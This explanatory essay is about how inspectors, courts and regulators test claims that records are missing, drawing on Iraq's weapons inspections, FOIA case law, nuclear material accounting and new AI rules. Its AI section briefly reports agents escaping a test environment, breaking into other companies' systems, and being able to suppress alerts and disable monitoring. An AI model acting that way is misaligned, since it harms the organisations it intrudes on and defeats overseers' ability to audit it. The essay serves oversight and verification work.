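# Claims that records do not exist in verification regimes, and how verifiers test them

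## Why verifiers depend on records, and what it means to say there are none

A no-records claim is an inspected party's statement that it has no documents or computer logs that would settle a question about its past conduct, because they were never made, or were lost or destroyed. Governments have made such claims about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, most famously Iraq in the 1990s, and similar disputes have begun over the logs of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the claims proved false and others largely true, but at the time they were hard to tell apart from outside. The verifier is the inspectorate, regulator, auditor or court-appointed expert that checks whether the inspected party has met its obligations. It rarely saw the events in question and can seldom look wherever it likes.

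### Declaring and checking

Verification usually starts with a declaration, the inspected party's formal account of what it has, made, used or destroyed, which the verifier then tests. The Security Council set up a system of this kind for Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and assigned a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. According to the Commission's report, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), Iraq would disclose everything, the Commission would verify the disclosures, and destruction under international supervision would follow. UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, wrote in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that the whole mandate presupposed complete cooperation by the Iraqi authorities.

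UNSCOM checked declarations by visiting sites, interviewing staff, asking other governments for information and studying documents. A site visit shows current conditions, and an interview yields what someone remembers, or is willing to say, years later. Documents are particularly valuable because a record such as a production ledger gives the number, date and place as written down at the time, often before anyone had a reason to distort them.

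Verifiers bring this evidence together in a material balance, an account in which both sides must come out equal:

made + acquired = used + lost + destroyed + still held

Suppose a state declares that it made 100 rockets, bought none and fired none. Inspectors count 60 in a depot, and the state says its soldiers blew up the other 40 with no inspector present, which is called unilateral destruction. The numbers add up, but the inspectors have only the state's word for the 40. The soldiers may have destroyed all, some or none of them. Those 40 rockets are a verification gap, a part of the declaration that the available evidence neither confirms nor refutes, so inspectors cannot conclude from the gap that the state still has them.

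Suppose the state produces a sheet from that night with 40 serial numbers, the location of the pit, the quantity of explosive and an officer's signature. The inspectors can compare the serial numbers with those in the depot, dig at the pit, look for the withdrawal in the explosives store's book and question the officer. The sheet proves little by itself, because anyone could have typed it afterwards. It lets the inspectors account for the rockets because each entry gives them something to check, and a false entry would probably conflict with what they find. Without the sheet they can still dig, but if they recover the remains of only 25 rockets, the other 15 are still unaccounted for.

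The declared total of 100 also needs support. If the factory made 120, the state can hide 20 and still present a balance that closes. UNSCOM warned that many of its figures depended on accepting Iraq's basic declarations, and that a balance drawn up from declared totals did not mean anyone had verified those totals. The Commission declined to present a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm basis for either side of it.

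### Five different claims

When the inspectors ask for the destruction sheet and the state answers that there isn't one, the answer can mean any of five things.

- Nobody made the record. The soldiers worked in the dark and wrote nothing down, perhaps on orders.
- Somebody discarded it under a routine rule. A clerk filed the sheet, and five years later the depot shredded that year's files under its retention rule (the law, contract or internal policy that sets which records people must keep and for how long). On a computer the equivalent is a log that the system overwrites after 30 days without any person taking a decision.
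- Somebody destroyed it on purpose. An officer burned the sheet because of what it showed, or because he feared who might read it.
- War or accident destroyed it. A bomb hit the archive, a cellar flooded, a disk failed.
- Somebody searched and did not find it.

If nobody wrote a record, no search will find a copy, and inspectors have to work from other evidence. If a clerk filed one, other people handled it, a duplicate may have gone to headquarters, and a register may still list it. A claim that records were deliberately destroyed is the most likely to arouse suspicion, but it doesn't settle whether the weapons still exist. An officer could burn the records and keep the rockets, or get rid of both. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq unilaterally destroyed supporting documents along with weapons.

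"We searched and did not find it" is weaker than it may sound, because it only describes a search. It is consistent with any of the other four explanations, and also with a sheet in a cabinet nobody opened. Inspected parties often fail to distinguish these claims. Iraq repeatedly told UNSCOM that documents "no longer exist or cannot be located", which are two different statements. The Commission concluded in the United Nations letter that the claim had often turned out to be false, either because inspectors found precisely such documents or because Iraq changed its position and produced them.

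A claim that no records exist can be false without being a lie. The official who answers the inspectors may not know what records a distant depot kept, and a company can also be unaware of its own affairs. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in November 2026 that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents (AI systems that act by themselves over many steps) are doing. Her officials had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

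Claiming that a record does not exist is different from refusing to hand over one that does. Iraq sometimes also refused, telling UNSCOM that a document was not relevant to its work. The Commission replied that relevance was for the Commission to judge. In July 1998 its inspectors were holding a document on Iraq's use of special munitions in the 1980s, with figures showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and kept it, despite the Security Council's demands.

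A recent dispute over AI also belongs under refusal, judging by the public allegations. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents and accused it of obstructing state investigations, as Johnson reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). In the complaint, which The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes at second hand, the state alleges that OpenAI's answer to subpoenas consisted of public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. The complaint, as quoted, accuses OpenAI of withholding material, which is different from OpenAI claiming that it has no logs.

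Refusing to produce a record and not having one call for different remedies. A verifier facing a refusal knows what it wants and needs either the power to get it or a compromise, such as reading the document on site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, whatever the withheld material would have shown. But someone who has no record cannot comply with any order to produce it.

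### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can accept a false no-records claim. In the invented case, it then writes off the 40 rockets and the state keeps them. UNSCOM made a similar mistake in Iraq. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries, left the country, and the Commission then received a large cache of documents on the prohibited programmes. These and later disclosures persuaded it that Iraq had very substantially misled it for four years. It had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council, and it traced most of them to taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

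The opposite error is to treat a true claim as proof of concealment. If the soldiers did blow up the rockets but nobody wrote it down, the state has no way to satisfy the inspectors, who take the lack of records as a sign of bad faith. UNMOVIC said that Iraq after 1995 was trying to prove a negative, in many cases "a mission impossible", and concluded that demanding such proof leads to unending inspections. Iraq complained that inspectors would want more whatever it did.

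A verifier who has been too trusting is likely to become too skeptical. UNMOVIC wrote that once false statements had deceived the inspectors, it became almost impossible for Iraq to produce evidence that would remove doubts that more remained undisclosed.

This problem involves a dispute about who bears the burden of proof. In August 1998 Iraq declared that UNSCOM must certify its disarmament unless the Commission could show that Iraq still held prohibited items. The Commission refused, and argued in the United Nations letter that reversing the burden would create a high risk of serious error because Iraq controlled access to the most fundamental information. That is a good argument for making the inspected party disclose what it has, but a much weaker one for making it produce records that were never written. The Commission did not distinguish between the two. How hard a verifier should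 try to avoid wrongly certifying disarmament, at the risk of wrongly refusing to certify it, also depends on what the missing items could do.

### What limits access

Few verifiers will ever have the rights that the Security Council gave its inspectors in Iraq, who could in principle go anywhere at any time. UNMOVIC thought those powers unlikely to serve as a blueprint for future inspections. Even these powers were limited, because the inspectors had to respect Iraq's sovereignty. Iraq relied on this to contest visits to "sensitive sites" and to shut inspectors out of certain presidential sites.

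Military secrecy gives an honest state a reason to resist. Iraq accused UNSCOM of gathering intelligence that others might use against it, and UNMOVIC conceded that close help from a few governments had created a strong perception that the Commission was under American influence. Companies worry similarly about trade secrets. In AI, the sensitive material is the models, data and code, and Baker and colleagues treat protecting them from theft as a condition any verification scheme must meet. Privacy is also a concern, since a log of what an AI system did may contain what its customers typed.

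Time and staff are also constraints. Many people expected UNSCOM to finish within about a year, but it worked from 1991 to 1998. When its successor began inspections in late 2002, American and other forces were already gathering in the Gulf. Engineers who had worked on chemical processes, fermentation or missiles were scarce, and so were translators who knew both the technology and Iraqi jargon. UNSCOM's small headquarters staff both ran the inspections and assessed the results, which left them little time to absorb the huge quantities of information from outside. This is a serious handicap in testing a claim that no records exist, because inspectors may demand a document they already hold but have not had time to read.

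### The records that AI development leaves

AI development produces records of its own, most of them logs, which a computer system writes automatically as events happen.

| Record | What it contains | What a verifier could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Time-stamped measurements from a training run, the computation that produces or changes a model | Whether the run took place when and as the developer declared |
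| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the model's parameters partway through a run | Whether the declared training leads from one copy to the next |
| Job-scheduler data | Who started which job, on which chips, for how long | Whether declared work accounts for the machines' time |
| Billing data | Charges for rented chips, storage and power | The same question, from figures that a supplier may also hold |
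| Evaluation results | Scores and raw answers from tests of a model | Whether the developer ran the tests, and what it knew by when |
| Transcripts of agents' actions | The commands, messages and web requests of AI agents | What an agent did during an incident |

The material balance also applies to computing. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, checking that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes accounting for how known data centres are used. In another invented case, 1,000 chips running for 30 days supply 720,000 chip-hours. If a developer shows records for a training run that used 500,000 chip-hours and reports that the scheduler data for the other 220,000 are gone, the verifier faces the same kind of gap as with the rockets. Baker and colleagues propose to narrow such gaps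 with security features in chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and power sensors, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these. For now, a verifier would depend mostly on records that the developer writes and controls.

Transcripts have already proved useful. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, and that Anthropic, a rival developer, then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Unlike paper archives, however, such records may lack an entry because the system being monitored prevented it, without any employee deciding to leave it out. California's complaint, according to the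 Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), cites OpenAI's own finding that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

At the end of 2026, the right to ask for these records depends on where the developer does business. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can demand technical documentation, though Hardwareluxx notes a dispute over whether the law covers tests a company runs before releasing a model.

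No American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents (Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*), and the safety accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September creates no enforceable requirements (IANS, *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*). State attorneys general can issue subpoenas, as Alabama's did in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026) and California's did in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). China's government has wide powers over its technology companies, but according to Delo, many of the best technical experts work in private institutes with no authority to inspect a developer's internal logs.

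No international inspection regime for AI exists. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September have no verification or enforcement mechanisms (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that involves AI, but the American account of the agreement includes no way to check compliance (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still calls for further research and testing to identify arrangements that both countries could accept.

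## Making the claim specific and asking whether a record should exist

A verifier can do little with the answer "we have no records", because almost anything it later finds would be compatible with that answer. Iraq's statement that documents "no longer exist or cannot be located" had this problem. So the verifier should first get a written statement that names a particular record and explains why it is absent. It can then ask whether anyone was required to make that record, or at least usually did.

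### Getting the answer in writing

The statement should come from a named official who knows the relevant filing or computer system. A liaison officer who reports that "the archive" has nothing is only repeating what he was told. American agencies use better-placed officials when they defend a search in court. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, the FBI relied on the head of its section for disseminating records, and the Justice Department on a senior lawyer in its Office of Information Policy. Officials can make such declarations under penalty of perjury, according to a legal guide from the U.S. Department of Justice. An international inspectorate usually can't prosecute anyone for a false statement, and an official in a dictatorship may sign whatever his superiors want. His signed statement is still useful because it gives the inspectors someone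 to interview and an account that the state can't change later without explaining why.

The official should say what kind of record is missing, what site and period it would cover, and which custodian (the person or system responsible for holding it) should have had it. The official should also say which of the five explanations for a missing record applies. The verifier should ask for a separate answer for each custodian, since a depot may have shredded its copy while headquarters has merely failed to find another.

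If the record was destroyed, the verifier needs the date, the names of whoever ordered it and whoever carried it out, and a copy of the retention rule they followed. The verifier also needs a description of the search: the systems and cabinets checked, the people asked, the search terms, the range of file dates, and the days on which the search took place. The range of file dates is easy to overlook, but a search limited to files from 1991 will miss a summary typed in 1994.

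In the invented example, the AI developer could not account for 220,000 chip-hours because its scheduler data was gone. If the developer says only that "the data are no longer available", a verifier has nothing to check. An engineer could instead write that the scheduler deletes job records after 90 days under a policy from January, that the deletion job for the last of the March records ran on 29 June, and that she searched the backups for the cluster's job numbers on 3 November and found none. The verifier could then read the policy, look for the deletion job in the system's log, check whether April's records disappeared on the same schedule, and repeat the search.

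A British minister once gave a fairly good answer of this kind. When a member of parliament asked how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium had been unaccounted for at British nuclear sites since 1960, Norman Lamont replied that comparable figures did not exist for the years before 1970 (Hansard, 1981). The nuclear industry had introduced "material unaccounted for" as an accounting concept only in April 1970. Anyone could test that by reading accounting manuals from the 1960s. But the answer covered only a calculated figure. The measurements needed to calculate it might still exist, so a verifier who got this reply should ask for them next.

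An honest official who is pressed for detail may start to guess. For example, he may know only that a file isn't in the cabinet, suppose that somebody threw it out during an office move, and by the third draft state this as fact. If it later proves wrong, the inspectors will think he lied. The statement should therefore separate what the official saw or did from what he infers. The verifier should also ask the party at the outset to suspend routine deletion, or more records may disappear while the two sides discuss the wording.

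### What each explanation predicts

Each of the five explanations would normally leave different traces.

| Claim | Traces to expect if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made the record | No blank form, register entry or database field for it; no such records of similar events | Records of the same kind from the weeks before and after |
| Somebody discarded it under a routine rule | A disposal order or a deletion job; other files of the same age also gone | Older files of the same kind still on the shelf |
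| Somebody destroyed it on purpose | An order, a witness, or a deletion command outside the usual schedule; a loss confined to one subject | Later documents that quote from it |
| War or accident destroyed it | A fire report, photographs of the damage, repair bills; unrelated files from the same room also gone | Evidence that staff had moved the files before the fire |
| Somebody searched and did not find it | Notes of where people looked, when, and with what terms | Places in the filing plan that nobody searched |

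Inspectors do better to write these predictions down before they look, because afterwards almost any document can seem to fit. They often learn more from the pattern of missing records than from any one document. A fire destroys whatever was in the room, and a 90-day deletion rule removes every job older than 90 days. If the only missing files concern the month or building that inspectors asked about, neither explanation fits well.

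These predictions are rough, though. Disposal orders are also records, and a clerk may have discarded them too. An official who wants to get rid of a file can also use a routine rule as cover, by bringing the annual shredding forward or shortening the retention period. The verifier should check when the party adopted the rule and whether it applied the rule consistently before anyone asked for the file.

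### When a search is good enough

American courts have dealt with a narrower version of this problem for half a century. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request records from federal agencies, and agencies often reply that they have none. Requesters can't search the agency's files themselves. If they sue, a judge has to decide how much the agency must show before the court believes it.

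Much of the law comes from Harold Weisberg's suit to obtain the FBI's scientific tests of evidence from the assassination of President Kennedy. An FBI agent, John Kilty, swore in two affidavits in 1975 that his searches had turned up nothing the bureau had not already released. In *Harold Weisberg, Appellant, v. United States Department of Justice et al* (1980), the D.C. Circuit refused to accept the affidavits. According to *Harold Weisberg, Appellant, v. U.S. Department of Justice, et al* (1983), the court objected that Kilty had not identified which files were searched or who searched them, had shown no systematic approach to finding documents, and had given Weisberg too little detail to challenge.

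The dispute had come down to three sets of material, and the FBI or the trial judge had an innocent explanation for each. The first was a photographic plate from a test of a lead smear on a kerbstone near the shooting. The FBI admitted that the plate had existed, but an agent thought somebody must have thrown it out in one of the laboratory's periodic clear-outs. The second was a set of computer printouts from tests of a bullet fragment and of residue from the car's windscreen. The trial judge guessed that nobody had kept them because worksheets repeated their contents. The third was a report on the president's shirt that perhaps nobody had ever written. One agent remembered asking a colleague to examine the shirt, but more than a dozen years earlier he had testified that he examined it himself. The appeals court found all three explanations plausible but sent the case back, because plausible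 explanations could not replace a properly documented search.

Kilty searched again in 1981 and answered questions about it under oath. He had spent parts of ten days searching. He told a meeting of the laboratory's unit chiefs what he was looking for and asked three specialists where such plates might be. He gave the numbers of the rooms he searched. He also went through old test data from unrelated cases in case somebody had misfiled the plate. He found neither the plate nor the shirt report. The printouts had never been missing. He had shown them to Weisberg in March 1975, and Weisberg had said he didn't want them.

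This time the FBI won. The judges held that the search only had to be adequate, even if further documents "might conceivably exist". An agency has to show beyond material doubt that its search was "reasonably calculated to uncover all relevant ...", and what is reasonable depends on the case. Once the FBI had shown this, it did not have to prove what became of the plate. The court kept one exception for cases in which an agency's failure to find documents known or thought to be in its files is "inherently unbelievable".

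There are good reasons to judge the search rather than whether the record exists. No search can prove that a document exists nowhere, and a determined requester can always think of another place to look. Weisberg, for example, wanted the FBI to search its Dallas office too. The court considered where the material would have gone. Laboratory plates and examiners' notes stayed in Washington, and headquarters kept copies of the final reports that went to Dallas, so searching the Dallas office would have been fruitless. This test gives an honest agency a way to finish, which Iraq never had with the UN inspectors.

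Under a later D.C. Circuit order (2005), the affidavit must give the search terms and the type of search, and state that staff searched all files likely to contain relevant material "(if such records exist)". The official therefore vouches only for the search. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, applies the same test. The duty can apply to each office separately. In *Michele Steinberg, Appellant, v. United States Department of Justice* (1994), the D.C. Circuit approved the FBI's search but sent the case back, partly because it had considerable doubt about the search at one prosecutor's office in Boston.

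A judge ordered the CIA to search its operational files for 1,400 reported sightings of live American prisoners after the Vietnam War, and for records of aerial imagery, reconnaissance and rescue operations. The CIA answered that it had found nothing. In *Roger Hall v. CIA* (2025), the D.C. Circuit found the agency's list of search terms inadequate on its face. The CIA had searched for "Vietnam" but not "Laos", although many of the alleged sightings were in Laos. It had searched for "image" but not "imagery", "reconnaissance", "rescue" or "live sighting". Its lawyer could not tell the judges whether a search for a plural would also find the singular.

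The CIA argued that more specific terms might have excluded relevant documents, but the judges replied that nothing prevented it from running several searches and combining the results. The CIA also said that it had listed only some of the terms it used. It never disclosed the rest, and the court declined to assume a broader search that nobody had described. The CIA had to search again or give a proper explanation. The court did not decide whether the reports exist. But without the list of terms, nobody outside the agency could have seen how weak the "no records" answer was, so a verifier should insist on the complete list and the settings of the search tool.

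The person asking also has to be specific. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes a case in which a man named White gave the government an FBI file number, his brother's name and a prosecutor's name. The agency searched the one system that matched those details and found nothing. The court held that the search was adequate because adequacy depends on a search's parameters, not its outcome. Inspectors who ask for "all documents on the programme" risk getting a narrow search and a truthful answer that nothing was found.

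Verifiers should borrow the test with some caution. American judges generally accept a detailed affidavit that an agency submits in good faith, but inspectors may be dealing with a government that has already deceived them, so inspectors should watch the search or repeat part of it themselves. The process can also be slow. The appeal court ruled on the CIA requests 22 years after they were made in 2003.

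FOIA and inspections also have different purposes. FOIA covers only the documents an agency still has, so it does not reach a record that somebody burned before the request. Weisberg asked the court to order new tests of the kerbstone and the shirt if the old results could not be found, but the judges refused because the law does not require agencies to create documents. Inspectors of weapons or AI systems want to know what happened, so if a thorough search finds nothing, they should stop asking for the document and look for other evidence.

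### Showing that a record was due

A careful search that finds nothing is hard to interpret until the verifier knows whether the record should have been there. The verifier has to establish that a rule covered this party and this type of record at the time of the event, and that the retention period had not expired. A bookkeeper who shredded a file in year six under a five-year retention rule did nothing wrong, even if the file would have been useful later.

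Nuclear material is subject to detailed record-keeping rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the IAEA's model for its agreements with these states. Each state divides its nuclear facilities into material balance areas, and operators record what enters, leaves and remains in each one. The state must arrange for two sets of records in each area and keep them for at least five years.

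Accounting records cover every change in the inventory, the measurements behind each stocktaking, and all later corrections. For each batch they must identify the material, the date of the change and, where appropriate, the area it came from or went to. Operating records cover the calibration of tanks and instruments, sampling, and how staff prepared for and carried out each stocktaking. They must also describe what staff did to find the cause and size of any accidental loss. So if a state says that some plutonium went down a drain in an accident, there should also be a record of the investigation, which the IAEA can ask for.

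The same system puts copies of much of the information outside the state's control. States use these records to prepare their reports to the IAEA, and must report inventory changes within 30 days of the end of the month. The agency sends back a statement of the book inventory twice a year. If an operator lawfully discards its ledgers after five years, the IAEA should still have what the state reported from them. It can also examine the surviving records, ask for clarification of any report, and make a special inspection if it considers the state's explanations inadequate.

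But INFCIRC/153 is only a model, so to show that a record was required, inspectors need the state's own agreement and the more detailed arrangements attached to it, which describe the records for each area. Some material is exempt, including material in mining and ore processing, so a missing mine ledger would not breach the model agreement. National law may also require records to be kept. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 75.31 General requirements* (2014) appears beside a rule requiring licensees to keep their safeguards records for at least five years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.23 Operating records* closely follows the IAEA's list.

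The rules for AI are newer and leave more gaps. Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the "high-risk" systems that the act regulates most closely, such as software that screens job applicants, must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep those logs for at least six months, to the extent they control them (Article 19), and must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18). A provider may therefore be within the law when it says that an eight-month-old log no longer exists, but it breaks the law if it has lost the technical documentation after three years.

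These duties did not apply at the end of 2026. An amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A verifier therefore can't use Article 19 to show that a log from 2026 had to be kept.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under Article 53, which has applied to newly released models since August 2025. Their developers must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists what it must contain, including the design of the training process, information about the training data, the amount of computation and the training time. For the most capable models, it also requires evaluation results. A developer could write an accurate description of all this and then delete the underlying training logs without breaching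 Article 53, so a verifier who wants those logs has to find another rule that required the developer to keep them.

The European Commission has some ways to test the description. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline, so the procedure produces much of the precision that a verifier should look for in a no-records claim. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model through a programming interface or the source code. An evaluation can show what the finished model does now, but not necessarily what happened during training.

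New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep their test results, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, for as long as a model remained in use and for five years afterward. Lawmakers amended the act before its start date, so a verifier must rely on the final text. Even the final text can't be applied to a log that a developer deleted in 2026.

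Where no law applied, a contract or the party's own policy may have required the record. Past practice is also evidence that a record should exist. If a laboratory logged 50 evaluations of a model in the same format and has nothing for the fifty-first, it has a gap to explain, even if no regulator required logs. Whether a court would also penalise the party for the loss is a separate question.

### Honest organisations lose records too

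A verifier who establishes that a record should exist still does not know why it is missing. Even governments that tried to account for their own nuclear weapons material, without pressure from inspectors, could not make their accounts balance.

Britain published an account of its military plutonium, *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, in 2000. Aldermaston makes the plutonium parts of British warheads, and staff had recorded each movement of material between sites. By the reviewers' count, the site had acquired 16.83 tonnes of plutonium up to March 1999 and had sent away or used up 13.61 tonnes, which should have left 3.22 tonnes. The audited stock was 3.51 tonnes, 0.29 tonnes more than the records implied. The difference was 1.7% of everything Aldermaston had acquired.

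An unexplained surplus is unlikely to be a sign of theft, but it means the records were wrong or incomplete. Some of the reasons are known. The original documents for early transfers from Sellafield, the main source of the plutonium, had been destroyed. A few early records gave no origin, so the reviewers had to enter 0.37 tonnes as coming from "unidentified sites". Staff never had to keep consolidated records that traced plutonium from a reactor through reprocessing.

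The reviewers filled many of the gaps from other papers. Sellafield's annual accounts preserved the details of the transfers whose original documents were missing, and the reviewers used movement orders to build substitutes for Aldermaston's missing accounts. They had very high confidence in the figures for the 1980s and 1990s and less in those from before the mid-1960s. Ordinary neglect and disposal would be expected to leave more gaps in older records. If the records had been complete except for two years in the 1970s, the same 0.29 tonnes would have been much harder to explain innocently.

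The UK Ministry of Defence's *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006) extended the exercise to uranium. The ministry's declared stock of highly enriched uranium was 21.9 tonnes, compared with 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, according to Hansard (2002).

The American differences were greater still. The United States published its plutonium account in 1996 and a similar one for highly enriched uranium in 2001. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* (2009), recorded and measured stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes of plutonium and 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. The panel, a group of independent experts, thought this reasonable for the period because it was at most a few per cent of production, but noted that the two amounts together are equivalent to more than 1,000 nuclear weapons.

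Many small causes add up to such a total. Material sticks inside pipes and equipment, early instruments were crude, waste contains traces too small to measure well, and workers spilled material before anyone weighed it. Clerks also made typing errors and rounded figures. The Americans had better sources than most governments would: the original ledgers at each site, data that the sites had reported to a national system since the 1960s, and summaries going back to the late 1940s. Even so, officials announced at a June 1994 press conference that the United States had produced 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and that figure proved wrong. The panel advises distrusting management reports and personal recollections unless better sources support them.

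These accounts are imperfect evidence of innocent loss because both governments audited themselves and some of the figures remain secret, including the details of plutonium transfers between the two countries. An outsider can't rule out that some of the American shortfall was theft, although the operators and the Department of Energy investigated each difference partly to exclude that. The accounts do show that a state with years to prepare and full access to its own archives can volunteer an embarrassing discrepancy and still be unable to explain it.

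Records that survive can also mislead. A report on a waste shaft at Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland, gave the impression that 170 kilograms of uranium-235 had vanished between 1965 and 1968. Government safeguards specialists traced the apparent loss to a misunderstanding of the accounting terms in records that were then 30 years old, and found no evidence of theft or diversion (Hansard, 1999). In another case there, workers dismantling an old fuel plant found 2.29 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Nuclear Engineering International reported that some of it had been trapped in ventilation ducts and equipment. For years campaigners had cited unexplained differences in the site's nuclear material accounts as a sign of lax control, while the operator attributed them to the accounting process.

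Modern accounting has reduced the problem without ending it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25* lists an apparent gain of 1.121 kilograms of plutonium at Sellafield and an apparent loss of about a tonne of low-enriched uranium at Springfields, a fuel factory. Financial records also go missing, even when an organisation knows that auditors will ask for them every year. The National Audit Office's *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts* reports that the head of the office declined to give the ministry's 2024-25 accounts a clean opinion, partly because the ministry lacked accounting records for some capital projects. The UK Defence Journal reported that the missing records concerned more than £6 billion of assets. The cause was the misclassification of past spending by the Atomic Weapons Establishment,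 which runs Aldermaston, and some of that spending dated back to 2007.

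## Searching for traces of records through documents, people and outside parties

When a record should exist and the inspected party can't produce it, the verifier can look for traces of it elsewhere. Other papers may cite it, the clerk who filed it may remember it, and a supplier may have kept its own copies of the correspondence. Inspectors exposed Iraq's undeclared work on the nerve agent VX using purchase records, suppliers' information, document searches, interviews, defectors' accounts and chemical sampling. UNMOVIC believed that only such a combination could have produced indisputable evidence.

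### References, numbers and copies

Documents refer to other documents. A letter cites the letter it answers, minutes mention an annex, and an annual report adds up monthly returns. Inspectors can list every document cited in the papers they hold, with its date, author and reference number, cross off the ones they have seen, and ask for the rest one by one. Totals also suggest that other records existed, because somebody had to compile them. For example, the figures in the Air Force document on chemical bombs that inspectors briefly held in 1998 presumably came from reports by lower units.

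A citation shows that its author thought the document existed or soon would. If a state says that an officer burned a destruction sheet in 1991, but a memo from 1993 quotes serial numbers from it, then a copy or somebody's notes must have survived the fire. A promise that "a report will follow" is much weaker evidence, because the report may never have existed. The document containing the citation may also be unreliable. UNMOVIC wrote that its inspectors received forged and misleading documents, as well as drafts and diary entries that they had to assess with care.

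This method takes a lot of reading. A second translator's version of a document often differed from the first, sometimes markedly, and checking every page of the poultry-farm papers this way would have taken an enormous effort. Inspectors also need to keep their own files in order. UNMOVIC admitted that neither it nor UNSCOM had a good system for registering material, and that some documents were lost, misplaced or stolen.

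A quicker check is to look for gaps in numbered records. Suppose a depot gives each outgoing letter the next number in a register, and its file holds letters 211 to 240 except for 223 to 226. The register may still give the date, addressee and subject of the four missing letters. If somebody has also torn out that page of the register, the inspectors still know that four letters probably existed and roughly when they were sent.

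Gaps often have innocent causes. A clerk may spoil a form and throw it away, an office may reserve a block of numbers and never use it, and secret letters may go into a separate register. Databases often skip a number when an entry fails to save. Inspectors should check how common gaps are in the rest of the series. If about one number in 50 is missing throughout, four missing in a row from the week of the claimed destruction need an explanation. A party that knows inspectors will check the numbering can copy out a new register with no gaps, so inspectors should compare the register with letters that recipients kept.

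Serial numbers on equipment allow a similar comparison between the maker's list, the owner's inventory and what inspectors find. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons, recovered papers giving the serial number and fate of all 819 Scud missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied to Iraq. Iraq had reportedly never shown these papers to the UN. The comparison works only if the verifier has recorded the numbers. In September 1991, UN inspectors did not note the markings on many empty bombs before letting Iraq destroy them. UNMOVIC recounts that the inspectors later had to ask Iraq for video footage to work out how many of the bombs were meant for biological agents.

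A second copy may be easier to find than the original. Many official papers carry a distribution list of the offices that received them, and each office files and discards its papers separately. A finance or transport office may keep a copy for years because nobody there thinks it important. Recipients may also have kept emails, and backups may preserve files deleted from the main system. Sellafield's annual accounts served this purpose in Britain's plutonium review.

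Asking for copies takes little effort if the party cooperates, and it can produce the record itself. But a distribution list only shows who was supposed to get a copy, and an officer may have delivered a very sensitive paper by hand. The party also learns from a request which copies to remove. Inspectors should ask all the recipients on the same day, and if they have access to the recipients' files, they should search them before mentioning the document to anyone.

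### Interviewing the people who handled the record

Verifiers can learn from interviews how an office worked and where to look next. In Iraq, inspectors often asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer, and UNMOVIC found that this rarely worked. It recommended that interviewers know the subject thoroughly and plan who will ask each question and when.

The typist, filing clerk, storekeeper and driver are worth interviewing as well as the record's author and his superiors, because they may know more about what happened to the record and may have had less preparation. According to UNMOVIC, staff at an Iraqi vaccine plant must have noticed new walls and a change in who paid their salaries when the plant was turned over to biological weapons work, but inspectors never questioned them.

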